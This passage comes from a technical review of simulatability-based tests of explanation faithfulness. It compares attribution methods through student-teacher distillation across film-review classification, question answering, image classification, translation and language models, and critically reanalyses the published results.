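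Withholding the highlights at test time removes this advantage, because the student then has nothing to decode. During training the student already has the label, so a highlight that depends only on the label adds no information. With the attention loss, the coded highlights even do harm by pulling the student's attention towards the opening of the review regardless of what it contains. When Pruthi and colleagues tried this scheme on a BERT-base student with 1,000 reviews, simulation accuracy fell from 91.5 to 82.8 per cent.

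Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, had proposed a similar contest in which the explanation is present at test time. An explainer picks a few words from a text and passes them to a "layperson", a simple linear classifier that has to reproduce the original classifier's output from those words alone. On IMDb film reviews with ten-word messages, the layperson matched the classifier 67.3 per cent of the time with random words, 86.3 per cent with words chosen by gradient times input, and 93.1 per cent with the most-attended words. Pruthi and colleagues object that an explainer could signal the label by sending a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

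Treviso and Martins had anticipated such codes, so when they trained an explainer model and a layperson model together, they banned very common words from the messages and usually hid the classifier's output from the explainer. On film reviews, people who read the messages, which averaged 2.7 words, recovered the classifier's output 96.75 per cent of the time. On natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the layperson model recovered 93.5 per cent of the outputs and people only 58 per cent, the lowest human score for any explainer on that task. Two models sharing a private code would produce a gap like this, although Treviso and Martins conclude only that the task needs more sophisticated explainers.

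Another remedy keeps the explanations at test time and corrects for leakage afterwards. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call an explanation leaking if a simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. They measure how much explanations help the simulator on leaking and non-leaking examples separately, then average the two results with equal weight. They don't regard leaking as a fault in itself, since they estimate that human explanations leak about 85 per cent of the time in one dataset and 97 per cent in another.

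Pruthi and colleagues reply that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks and misleading if nearly all do. For example, if 999 of 1,000 explanations merely encode the label, and a simulator would have been right on 80 per cent of those texts without them, the benefit in the leaking group is 0.20. The remaining text contributes −1, 0 or 1 and has the same weight as the other 999 together, so the final score is −0.4, 0.1 or 0.6 depending on that one text.

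Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used people as simulators. Pruthi and colleagues say their design differs from this study too in withholding explanations at prediction time, but one of the study's two tests already did this. In that test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same inputs again. None of the five explanation methods produced a significant gain, and the largest, for LIME, was 5.7 points (p = 0.20). Some participants said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. Pruthi and colleagues' real advance was to replace people with models, which can train on thousands of examples.

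Withholding explanations at test time doesn't block every leak. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using large language models as simulators. The simulator read explained examples in its prompt and predicted a classifier's output on unexplained texts. An earlier protocol had replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop the simulator from classifying the texts itself. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, for instance "surgeon". It outscored every real explanation method, because it revealed what Class_0 stood for and the simulator could already recognise a surgeon's biography. Such a hint is much less useful to a student that trains on thousands of labelled reviews.

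### Human rationales as lessons

Before comparing attribution methods, Pruthi and colleagues checked that students could learn from explanations. They used BERT-base as the student and trained it on film reviews with human labels and rationales collected by Zaidan and colleagues. Because the teachers here are people whose labels are treated as correct, simulation accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy.

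| Student | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| With rationales, multitask learning | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| With rationales, attention loss | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

Training with the attention loss on 600 reviews with rationales gave slightly higher accuracy than training on 1,200 reviews without them. Marking the rationales roughly doubled the annotation time, so at this scale an hour of annotation yields about the same accuracy either way. The benefit also shrinks as the data grow, from 6.0 points to 2.9.

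Next they damaged the rationales by unmarking each highlighted token with a fixed probability. They repeated the training for probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found a correlation of −0.72 between the amount of damage and the student's performance. They take this as evidence that the score tracks the quality of an explanation, in what they admit is a simple sense. That sense is also narrow, because unmarking tokens makes a rationale less complete without adding wrong words. An attribution method is just as likely to fail by highlighting words that had no influence, and this experiment doesn't show how the score responds to that.

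### Seven attribution methods

In the main comparison, the teacher was a BERT-base classifier with 93.5 per cent accuracy on IMDb. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven attribution methods, each highlighting the 10 per cent of tokens it scored highest. Three were attention, LIME and integrated gradients. Two more used the gradient at each token, either its length ("gradient norm") or its product with the input. The last two were DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those on a blank reference input, and layer conductance, which extends integrated gradients to the neurons of a hidden layer.

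These methods differ widely in which words they select as important. Two random selections of 10 per cent of the tokens would share a tenth of their choices on average. LIME and attention shared 15 per cent, and LIME and gradient times input shared 11 per cent. Only layer conductance and integrated gradients, which are closely related, shared nearly half (49 per cent). The methods cannot all describe the same computation accurately unless the teacher's evidence is so redundant that many different selections would be sufficient.

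The students were two sizes of BERT and two recurrent networks (BiLSTMs), one with an attention layer and one without. They trained on reviews from the teacher's held-out test set. The three controls were no explanation, random highlights, and the "trivial" highlights that encode the label by their position. The table gives simulation accuracy in per cent for four of the settings.

| Highlights from | BERT-base, attention loss, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 8,000 reviews |
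|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 94.4 | 77.0 | 85.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 92.0 | 74.8 | 86.1 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
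| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention explanations helped both BERT students most, under both losses. A BERT-base student trained on 1,000 reviews with the teacher's attention scored 93.9 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent for one trained on 2,000 reviews without explanations. Integrated gradients and layer conductance usually ranked next, while LIME and the two plain gradient methods often added little.

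Pruthi and colleagues report that trivial explanations never beat the no-explanation control, but their own figures for the BiLSTM without attention contradict this. With 4,000 reviews, trivial highlights raised this student's simulation accuracy by 6.3 points and random highlights by 4.7, compared with 7.0 for the teacher's attention. Random highlights contain no information about the teacher, so their gain must come from the extra training task, perhaps because it steadies the training of a weak network. Trivial highlights may help in another way. The network has to work out the label to predict which stretch of the review to mark, so multitask learning trains it on the label twice. For this student, the fair comparison is with random highlights, which the teacher's attention beats by 2.3 points with 4,000 reviews and 1.9 with 8,000.

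Pruthi and colleagues use Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well two rankings of the methods agree. It is the share of method pairs that the rankings order alike minus the share that they order differently. It was 0.95 on average when they varied the learning rate and layer sizes of one student, but 0.64 between the two losses on the same student and 0.52 over all combinations of student and loss. Attention also stayed in first place when they changed the share of highlighted tokens to 5, 20 or 40 per cent.

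### Question answering

For question answering, the explanations link phrases in the question to phrases in the passage, and the score is F1, here the overlap between the student's answer and the teacher's. With 500 examples from human teachers, the student scored 28.9 without explanations, 31.2 with the ordinary attention loss and 37.3 with the alignment loss. Pruthi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a machine teacher based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT.

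| Student | 250 questions | 1,000 questions | 4,000 questions | 16,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 25.0 | 37.7 | 52.6 | 61.6 |
| With explanations, attention loss | 27.6 | 42.8 | 54.4 | 62.3 |
| With explanations, alignment loss | 32.9 | 46.9 | 55.5 | 62.2 |

The same explanations add 9.2 points to the student's score when it trains on 1,000 questions, but only 0.6 points when it trains on 16,000. In this task, they mostly help the student learn sooner what it would have learned from the answers alone. A small gain may therefore mean that the explanations are poor, or only that the student already has enough data.

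These explanations also differ in kind from the highlights on film reviews. The SpanBERT teacher had learned to produce them as a second output alongside its answers, so no attribution method was needed to extract them. This setup doesn't ensure that the links describe how the model finds an answer, but students still benefited from them.

### People as students

Pruthi and colleagues also tried the test on 30 crowdworkers. Each worker read 40 film reviews with the model's prediction explained and guessed the model's output on 20 others. One group saw explanations from LIME, another from attention and the third from random selection.

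Workers who saw LIME explanations guessed 68 per cent of the outputs correctly, those who saw attention 69 per cent, and those who saw random highlights 75 per cent. None of the differences was significant (the smallest p-value, for random against attention, was 0.14). The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction, and it had no group without explanations. But it does not support the idea that the ranking found with machine students also holds for people.

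The researchers chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. Otherwise, they reasoned, workers might judge the sentiment of each review themselves and predict the model's answer correctly most of the time. The same concern applies to the machine students, but the researchers don't describe any such balancing for them.

### Does a good lesson have to be a faithful explanation?

The test scores explanations by how useful they are to a student. Treating the most useful explanations as the most faithful goes a step further. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) describes the test as targeting "a notion of faithfulness being tied to the usefulness of explanations". There is some reason to connect the two, because highlights that accurately show what the teacher relied on should help a student rely on the same things and so reach the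 same outputs.

The question here is whether the teacher's explanations are faithful. Pruthi and colleagues did not test the faithfulness of the students' explanations. They ran no deletion experiments on the trained students and didn't check whether a student's attention, after training to match the highlights, described how that student reached its predictions.

For the teacher's explanations, the average $\tau$ between the student-based rankings and the rankings by the two deletion scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, was 0.39. If there are no ties, the two approaches order about 70 per cent of pairs the same way. This agreement is somewhat weaker than that among the students (0.52) or between the two deletion scores (0.61). Individual values varied widely, from −0.06 for BERT-large with the attention loss to 0.76 for the BiLSTM without attention, both against sufficiency.

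The deletion scores and the student results conflict most strikingly for LIME. It had the best comprehensiveness (0.32, against 0.28 for attention and 0.17 for integrated gradients) and the best sufficiency (0.06, against 0.11 and 0.13). Yet the BERT-base student trained on 1,000 reviews did slightly worse with LIME's highlights than with none. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the deletion scores favour LIME because it also works by deleting words.

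Another possible reason, compatible with LIME being faithful, is that an explanation describes one prediction, while a student needs something that holds for other texts. Suppose the teacher's prediction for a particular review depends on the word "Tuesday" because of some accident of its training. A faithful explanation would highlight "Tuesday", but it would teach the student badly, because attending to that word in other reviews wouldn't help.

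The opposite suspicion about attention is that it does well because the loss acts on the student's attention, making the teacher's attention the easiest target to match. Pruthi and colleagues answer with results from multitask learning, which does not constrain the student's attention, and especially with those from a BiLSTM student that has no attention layer. For that student, attention was the best type of explanation to learn from with 8,000 reviews and the third best with 4,000.

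A further result supports their answer. In the BiLSTM with an attention layer, trained with the attention loss on 1,000 reviews, layer conductance did better than attention (81.7 against 81.1 per cent), even though any built-in advantage for attention should have shown up there. The match between method and loss is therefore unlikely to explain all of attention's lead, though it may add to it for the BERT students. Their answer doesn't establish that attention describes the teacher's computation, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments had already shown that one model's attention can help another simply by indicating which words matter for the task.

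### Learning the task or learning the teacher

The teacher classified about 93.5 per cent of IMDb reviews correctly. A model that classified every review correctly would agree with the teacher just as often, even if it had never been trained on the teacher's outputs. The BERT-base student trained on 1,000 reviews without explanations agreed with the teacher on 91.5 per cent, so it could have gained two points just by classifying sentiment more accurately. Highlights on words like "enchanting" and "dreadful" would help it do that even if the teacher had based its predictions on something else.

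Simulation accuracy adds together two quantities that ought to stay apart. Let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy, $p$ the share of the teacher's correct verdicts that the student matches, and $q$ the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeats. Then

$$A = a\,p + (1-a)\,q = 0.935\,p + 0.065\,q$$

The teacher's mistakes have a weight of only 0.065, although they are the only cases where predicting the teacher's answer differs from judging the review correctly. The table below shows three imaginary students. Their simulation accuracies on an ordinary test set are those Pruthi and colleagues reported for no explanations (91.5) and for attention (93.9), but the values of $p$ and $q$ are invented.

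| Imaginary student | Teacher's correct verdicts matched ($p$) | Teacher's mistakes repeated ($q$) | Simulation accuracy, ordinary test set | Simulation accuracy, teacher wrong on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 96% | 27% | 91.5 | 61.5 |
| Has learned the task better | 98.5% | 27% | 93.9 | 62.8 |
| Has learned the teacher better | 96% | 64% | 93.9 | 80.0 |

The second and third students look the same on the ordinary test set, but they are 17 points apart on a set where the teacher is wrong half the time, like the one for the crowdworkers. Pruthi and colleagues give no separate figures for the teacher's mistakes, so their results are compatible with either interpretation.

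Some of their students agreed with the teacher more than 93.5 per cent of the time, which is the teacher's own accuracy, so they must have repeated some of its mistakes. With 8,000 reviews and the teacher's attention, BERT-base reached 96.6 per cent agreement, and by the formula it must have repeated at least 48 per cent of the mistakes. Without any explanations, the same student reached 94.9 per cent, so it could have repeated any share from 22 per cent upwards. Two copies of BERT will also tend to misread the same difficult reviews. The high scores therefore don't show that the explanations passed on anything specific to the teacher.

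The controls leave the same gap, because random and trivial highlights are useless for judging sentiment. Beating them shows only that an explanation is relevant to the task. The comparison also needs a control that is useful for the task but does not come from the teacher, such as a list of sentiment words or a human rationale. If students learned as much from that as from the teacher's attention, the score could not count as evidence that the attention was faithful.

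Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a control of this kind with three language models that answer questions about a passage. Another language model, the judge, had to predict each model's answer to a follow-up question, with or without the model's step-by-step reasoning on the first question. Llama-3's own reasoning improved the judge's exact predictions of Llama-3's answers by 24.0 points, while Mistral's reasoning improved them by 19.0 points and Qwen2.5's by 22.8. Across all six swaps, another model's reasoning gave at least 79 per cent of the gain that the model's own reasoning did. Since that reasoning came from a different model, most of the benefit must have come from information about the passage and the task. The remainder may be specific to the model. The judge saw the reasoning at prediction time, which Pruthi and colleagues' students did not,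 but in both designs explanations can improve predictions by giving information about the task rather than the model.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the model's mistakes, but their results show that this has limits. The classifier was wrong on half of their test examples, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, a simulator given only the task description and the class names scored above 70 per cent. It must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without any information about that classifier, presumably because the same texts misled both. On IMDb, the simulator gave the true label almost every time, whatever explanation it was given.

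The benchmark *ALMANACS* (2023) takes a different precaution by drawing its test questions from a different distribution than its training questions. Its designers reasoned that within a familiar distribution, a predictor can interpolate between known outputs without understanding the model. Using a teacher with a known flaw would make the test more discriminating. If the teacher were Ross and colleagues' digit classifier, a student that learned from faithful highlights on the grey patch should make the same errors as the teacher whenever the patch is misleading. Highlights on the digit's strokes would make the student better at reading digits but worse at predicting the teacher.

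## Students and teachers in vision, translation and language models

### Equal accuracy, different functions

Training a student on a teacher's outputs is usually called knowledge distillation, and engineers use it mainly to compress models. A small student often classifies better after training on a large teacher's probabilities than on the labels alone, because the probabilities contain extra information, for instance that a photograph of a wolf looks somewhat like a husky. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers and found that a student nearly as accurate as its teacher often has not learned to do what the teacher does.

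In their simplest experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly. With enough training data, a small network for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99 per cent of test images. For a larger network trained on small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80 per cent even after the researchers added synthetic images to its training set. When the training set was small, this student was more accurate than its teacher. As the set grew, agreement rose and accuracy fell. A student can only outperform its teacher by disagreeing with it, so here matching the teacher more closely conflicted with doing the task well.

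Stanton and colleagues also saw that raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two independently trained models with accuracies of 75 and 95 per cent must agree on at least 70 per cent of inputs. They therefore trained a second student in the same way on an independent teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. Any such agreement must come from knowing the task. In many cases the second student agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as that teacher's own student did. Pruthi and colleagues' experiments on text had no control like this.

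The students did not fully match their teachers even on the training images. In one experiment, agreement on those images was 79 per cent after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83 per cent after 5,000. But when the researchers started the student's weights three eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement reached nearly 100 per cent after training. This shows that a matching solution exists but ordinary training doesn't find it. An explanation loss might help by giving the student more information about where that solution is.

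### Matching heatmaps as well as outputs

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, tried this for images. Their explanation-enhanced distillation adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$L = \tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x;\tau)\,\|\,p_S(x;\tau)\big) + \lambda\Big[1 - \cos\big(E(T,x,\hat y_T),\,E(S,x,\hat y_T)\big)\Big]$$

The first term pulls the student's class probabilities $p_S$ towards the teacher's, $p_T$. The temperature $\tau$ divides the logits before the softmax, and a higher value gives unlikely classes more influence. The second term compares the teacher's and student's heatmaps, $E$, which show how much each image region contributed to the class $\hat y_T$ that the teacher predicts. Cosine similarity compares the heatmaps' patterns, so doubling all the student's values would leave the loss unchanged. If the teacher's map gives 4 to a bird and 0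 to the water behind it, and the student's gives 3 and 4, the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4.

For ordinary networks, the heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map of a late layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. The result here is a coarse 7 by 7 grid. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used B-cos networks, whose design reduces the whole computation for a given image to a single linear transformation of that image. The weights of this transformation serve as the explanation, which is therefore tied to the computation much more closely than a Grad-CAM map is.

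The table gives results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for a teacher with 73.3 per cent accuracy. Each cell shows the student's accuracy and then its agreement with the teacher, in per cent.

| Student | 50 images per class | 200 images per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the teacher | 23.3 / 24.8 | 47.0 / 50.2 | 69.8 / 76.8 |
| Ordinary distillation | 49.8 / 55.5 | 63.1 / 71.9 | 71.8 / 81.2 |
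| With Grad-CAM heatmaps | 54.9 / 61.7 | 64.1 / 73.2 | 71.8 / 81.6 |

As with film reviews and question answering, explanations help most when data are scarce. With B-cos networks and 50 images per class, the gains were larger still, at 8.6 points in accuracy and 10.0 in agreement with the teacher. The heatmaps also helped when the student learned only from unrelated photographs of scenes instead of ImageNet pictures, though its agreement with the teacher on ImageNet images rose from 16.7 per cent to only 22.1 per cent.

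A student trained on all the data without the teacher still agrees with it on 76.8 per cent of images, so the agreement added by the heatmaps need not all be specific to the teacher. Subtracting accuracy from agreement gives a rough measure of the part that is. The difference equals the share of images on which the student repeats the teacher's wrong answer, minus the share on which the student is right and the teacher is wrong. With 50 images per class, the heatmaps raised agreement by 6.2 points and accuracy by 5.1, so the difference rose by only 1.1 points, from 5.7 to 6.8. Most of the benefit with little data therefore looks like learning the task faster. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do not report a control with a second, independent teacher, which would have tested this more directly.

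The heatmaps are useful alongside the teacher's outputs but are a poor replacement for them. An earlier method, CAT-KD, matched similar heatmaps but trained on the true labels, and reached 32.2 per cent accuracy with 50 images per class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues converted it into their own method one change at a time. By far the largest improvement, from 35.0 to 53.1 per cent, came from replacing the labels with the teacher's probabilities and matching only the heatmap for the teacher's predicted class.

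### Does the student use the teacher's features?

The Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell land birds from water birds, allows a sharper test. In the version used here, every water bird in the training set appears on water and every land bird on land, so the background predicts the label perfectly. In earlier work, the same researchers had trained the teacher to use the bird instead. The student can't learn which feature to use from the teacher's outputs on the training images, since a model that relies on the background would give almost the same outputs, but it can learn this from the teacher's heatmaps. In the test images, the backgrounds are swapped.

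A student trained by ordinary distillation agreed with the teacher 95.5 per cent of the time on familiar combinations of bird and background, but 61.8 per cent of the time on swapped ones, so the usual test missed most of the difference between the two models. The next table gives Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' results on the swapped images, again as accuracy and agreement. Mixup trains on blends of two images. ReviewKD, a rival method, matches the internal features of teacher and student without using explanations.

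| Training | Ordinary distillation | With heatmaps | ReviewKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 passes through the data | 31.1 / 61.8 | 36.8 / 69.1 | 35.9 / 70.1 |
| With mixup | 29.4 / 62.6 | 42.4 / 74.6 | 41.8 / 71.3 |
| With mixup, five times longer | 37.9 / 69.2 | 47.7 / 80.2 | 49.3 / 79.5 |

The teacher is right on only 61.2 per cent of the swapped images. Because there are just two classes, these figures also determine how often the student matches the teacher's correct answers and how often it repeats the teacher's mistakes, provided they all cover the same images. With the longest training, the heatmaps raised the share of correct answers matched from 56 to 73 per cent, while the share of mistakes repeated barely changed, from 90 to 92 per cent. The wrong answer on a swapped image is the one the background suggests, so a student that relies on the background will repeat the teacher's mistakes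 anyway. The improvement came on images where the teacher had followed the bird rather than the background, which is good evidence that the heatmaps changed what the student relies on.

The change was partial. Even the best student trained with heatmaps got more than half of the swapped images wrong, so many of its answers still depended on the background. The test also does not show that the student learned anything specific to this teacher, because a person's outline of the bird might have had the same effect. ReviewKD did about as well without explanations, but unlike the heatmap method, it requires someone to match the student's layers to the teacher's. With four other student architectures, the heatmaps raised agreement from 55–59 per cent to 64–69 per cent.

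There is some evidence that students pick up a teacher's peculiarities. In one experiment, the student was a B-cos vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares 16 pixels wide. Its explanations therefore normally change when the image shifts by a few pixels and recover only after a shift of 16. The teacher was a convolutional network, which processes images in small overlapping windows, and its explanations repeated with every 4-pixel shift. After training on the teacher's heatmaps, the transformer's explanations also repeated every 4 pixels. Better knowledge of the task would not produce this pattern. The student's agreement with the teacher rose only from 70.1 to 71.8 per cent.

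### Marking what to ignore

A teacher's heatmap can also stand in for human annotations of what a model should not use. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, added text tags to chest X-rays, "ABC" for healthy patients and "XYZ" for those with pneumonia, so that a network could diagnose by reading the tag. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues can discourage this, but someone has to mark the tag in every image, and differentiating gradients a second time is slow. Zhang and colleagues instead penalise the activations, which are the values that a convolutional layer passes on:

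$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \big\| M^l \odot A^l \big\|_1$$

Here $A^l$ is the activation map of layer $l$, $K$ is the number of layers, and the mask $M^l$ is non-zero in regions the network should ignore. One network trained at 36.7 steps per second this way and at 12.5 with the gradient penalty.

To avoid the manual marking, they train a teacher on a small set of X-rays without tags, equal to 10 or 1 per cent of the data. Because the teacher was trained without tags, its gradients should be small where tags appear, so they mask every region where the gradients fall below a threshold. These masks also cover many harmless or useful parts of the image. The student isn't trained to match the teacher's predictions, and on the chest X-rays it outperformed both teachers.

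Swapping the tags in the test images directly measures how much a model relies on them. On the chest X-rays, the swap hardly changed the students' scores, and the teacher trained on 1 per cent of the data was about as useful as the one trained on 10 per cent. With randomly placed masks, two of the three student architectures still relied on the tags, so the location of the penalty mattered. In visual question answering, by contrast, random cues have worked about as well as real ones.

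The results were mixed on knee X-rays, which the network had to sort into five grades of arthritis. One architecture kept a good score but still relied somewhat on the tags, another continued to exploit them, and the third did not train well. Raising the threshold so that the masks covered more of each image surprisingly made two of the architectures more dependent on the tags.

Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty strength using validation images with swapped tags, and the Waterbirds students were selected using validation images that included swapped backgrounds. A practitioner who doesn't know which accidental pattern a model has picked up can't build such a validation set.

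### Attribution maps in translation

A translation model produces its output one word at a time, so an explanation of a translation is a table with a score for every pair of source word and target word. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) uses these tables, called attribution maps, to compare eight attribution methods. The teachers were two trained models, Marian-MT and the larger mBART. The students had Marian's architecture and learned from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs to translate German, French or Arabic into English.

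There is no explanation loss in this design. The researchers insert the map directly into the student's attention. Let $A = QK^\top/\sqrt{d}$ be the student's attention scores before the softmax, and let $E'$ be the teacher's map, rescaled so that the scores for each target word run from 0 to 1. The student then uses one of four combinations in place of $A$:

$$A + E', \qquad A \odot E', \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(A + E'), \qquad E'$$

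Element-by-element multiplication, the second operator, generally worked best, and averaging generally worked worst. The table shows BLEU scores for multiplication with Marian's maps. BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences between a translation and a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three columns compare the student's translations with human ones, and the last three compare them with the teacher's.

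| Source of the map | German, human | French, human | Arabic, human | German, teacher | French, teacher | Arabic, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
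| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how far the other tokens' vectors move. Value zeroing and attention take the top places in all three languages, and value zeroing comes first with mBART's maps. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over random reference points, always comes last.

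Part of the ranking reflects choices that have little to do with the methods. Layer gradient × activation is the same calculation as gradient × input, applied to a hidden layer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed it at the encoder's last layer and the other gradient maps at the first, so the choice of layer alone accounts for a 4-point BLEU difference in German. They averaged attention over all layers. Attention maps may also have an advantage because the student receives every map through its own attention.

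### What the maps give away

Gains of 20 or more BLEU points are very large for translation, but the student achieves them using the map at test time, which Pruthi and colleagues' design rules out. The map was also computed from the translation that the student has to produce.

For the German sentence "Ich habe den Hund gesehen" and the reference "I have seen the dog", the map has five columns, one for each English word. If the attribution method works well, the third column peaks at "gesehen" (seen) and the fifth at "Hund" (dog). The student can therefore work out the length of the reference and the order in which it translates the German words before writing anything. The map for "I saw the dog", an equally correct translation, would have four columns, so a map can help the student guess which of several good translations is the reference.

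Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to rank the methods. The ranking has the same problem, because a method could come first if its maps contain more information about the target sentence, even if they describe the teacher's computation less accurately. Random maps and nearly diagonal ones lowered the score by 2 to 4 points, so the content of the maps matters, but neither control contains real information about the target sentence. A fairer comparison would be with a word-alignment program given the same sentence pair but no information about the teacher.

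The large gains appear when the map goes into the encoder, which reads only the source sentence. The encoder's attention table has source words along both sides, while the map has target words along one, so the map's numbers can't mean the same thing in the encoder as they did in the teacher. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the encoder makes "future information accessible to the entire sequence".

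The map fits most naturally in the cross-attention, where the decoder draws on source words as it generates the translation, but most combinations tried there lowered the score. Replacing the student's cross-attention scores with the teacher's attention map lowered BLEU by about 10 points in German and French and 27 in Arabic. The researchers suspect that the student's translation diverges from the reference while the map remains aligned with the reference word by word.

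The experiments with the teacher's own translations come closer to measuring fidelity to the teacher. The students scored between 53 and 60 without maps and between 75 and 83 with the best maps. But these maps, too, were computed from the translations the students had to reproduce, and the students again had the maps at test time. To find out whether a student has learned from the explanations, the researchers would have to test it without them.

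In a final experiment, Nourbakhsh and colleagues investigated why some maps help more than others. They trained a separate small transformer, the Attributor, to reconstruct each method's maps from the source and target sentences, then checked how often it picked the same three highest-scoring source words for each target word. Across the eight methods, this overlap correlated with the student's BLEU score at between 0.88 and 0.97. The KL divergence between the full maps predicted the score poorly, so getting the top few words right seems to matter most.

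The maps that help a transformer most are those that another transformer can easily reproduce. This would explain attention's success without assuming that attention is faithful, because transformers readily produce attention-like patterns. It also suggests that much of a useful map could be worked out from the sentence pair, without looking inside the teacher. However, the Attributor was trained on the teacher's maps, so it may have learned some patterns specific to the teacher along with the general rules of word alignment.

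### Language models as students

The gap between accuracy and agreement also appears in language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using ordinary methods without an explanation loss. Distillation improved the smallest Qwen model by 10.4 per cent on mathematics and the 7-billion-parameter model by 0.2 per cent. But they found no significant correlation on mathematics between a student's performance and how often its answers agreed with the teacher's. Better teachers also didn't reliably produce better students.

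Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of student and teacher, and found that accurate students often did not reproduce the teacher's steps. They measured overlap in wording, which is crude because two people can write the same derivation in different words. They also cite a vision study by Guo and colleagues (2025), in which students generalised better from diverse teacher attention maps than from strict imitation.

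Hong and Roth tested explanations of language models in two ways. The first uses the judge described earlier, which predicts a model's answer to a follow-up question. The second follows Pruthi and colleagues more closely. A student model with 3 billion parameters trains on the teacher's answers, and a second student also trains to write out the teacher's explanations. Both then answer new questions without the teacher's explanations. The second student's loss is the usual next-word loss on both the explanation and the answer, so it does not constrain the student's attention.

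Some of the explanations were attributions written as sentences. An attribution method altered parts of the passage to find the sentence or word that most influenced the answer, and the result was put into a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the gain from each type of explanation, in percentage points of exactly matching answers.

| Explanation | Judge, Llama-3 | Judge, Mistral | Student, Llama-3 | Student, Mistral |
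|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| The same sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| The model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 3.3 |

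The most influential sentence is clearly better for the judge than the most influential word, but the type of attribution makes no noticeable difference for the students. Hong and Roth explain this by what the tests measure, since the judge can use an explanation immediately, whereas the student has to learn something from many explanations that still helps when they are no longer provided.

Another, simpler reason is probably that the judge does not see the passage. The paper's description of the method implies that it does, but the prompts printed in the appendix contain only the questions, the model's first answer and the explanation. If so, a quoted sentence would give the judge part of the passage that the follow-up question is about. The student always has the passage, so the quotation gives it no new information about the content.

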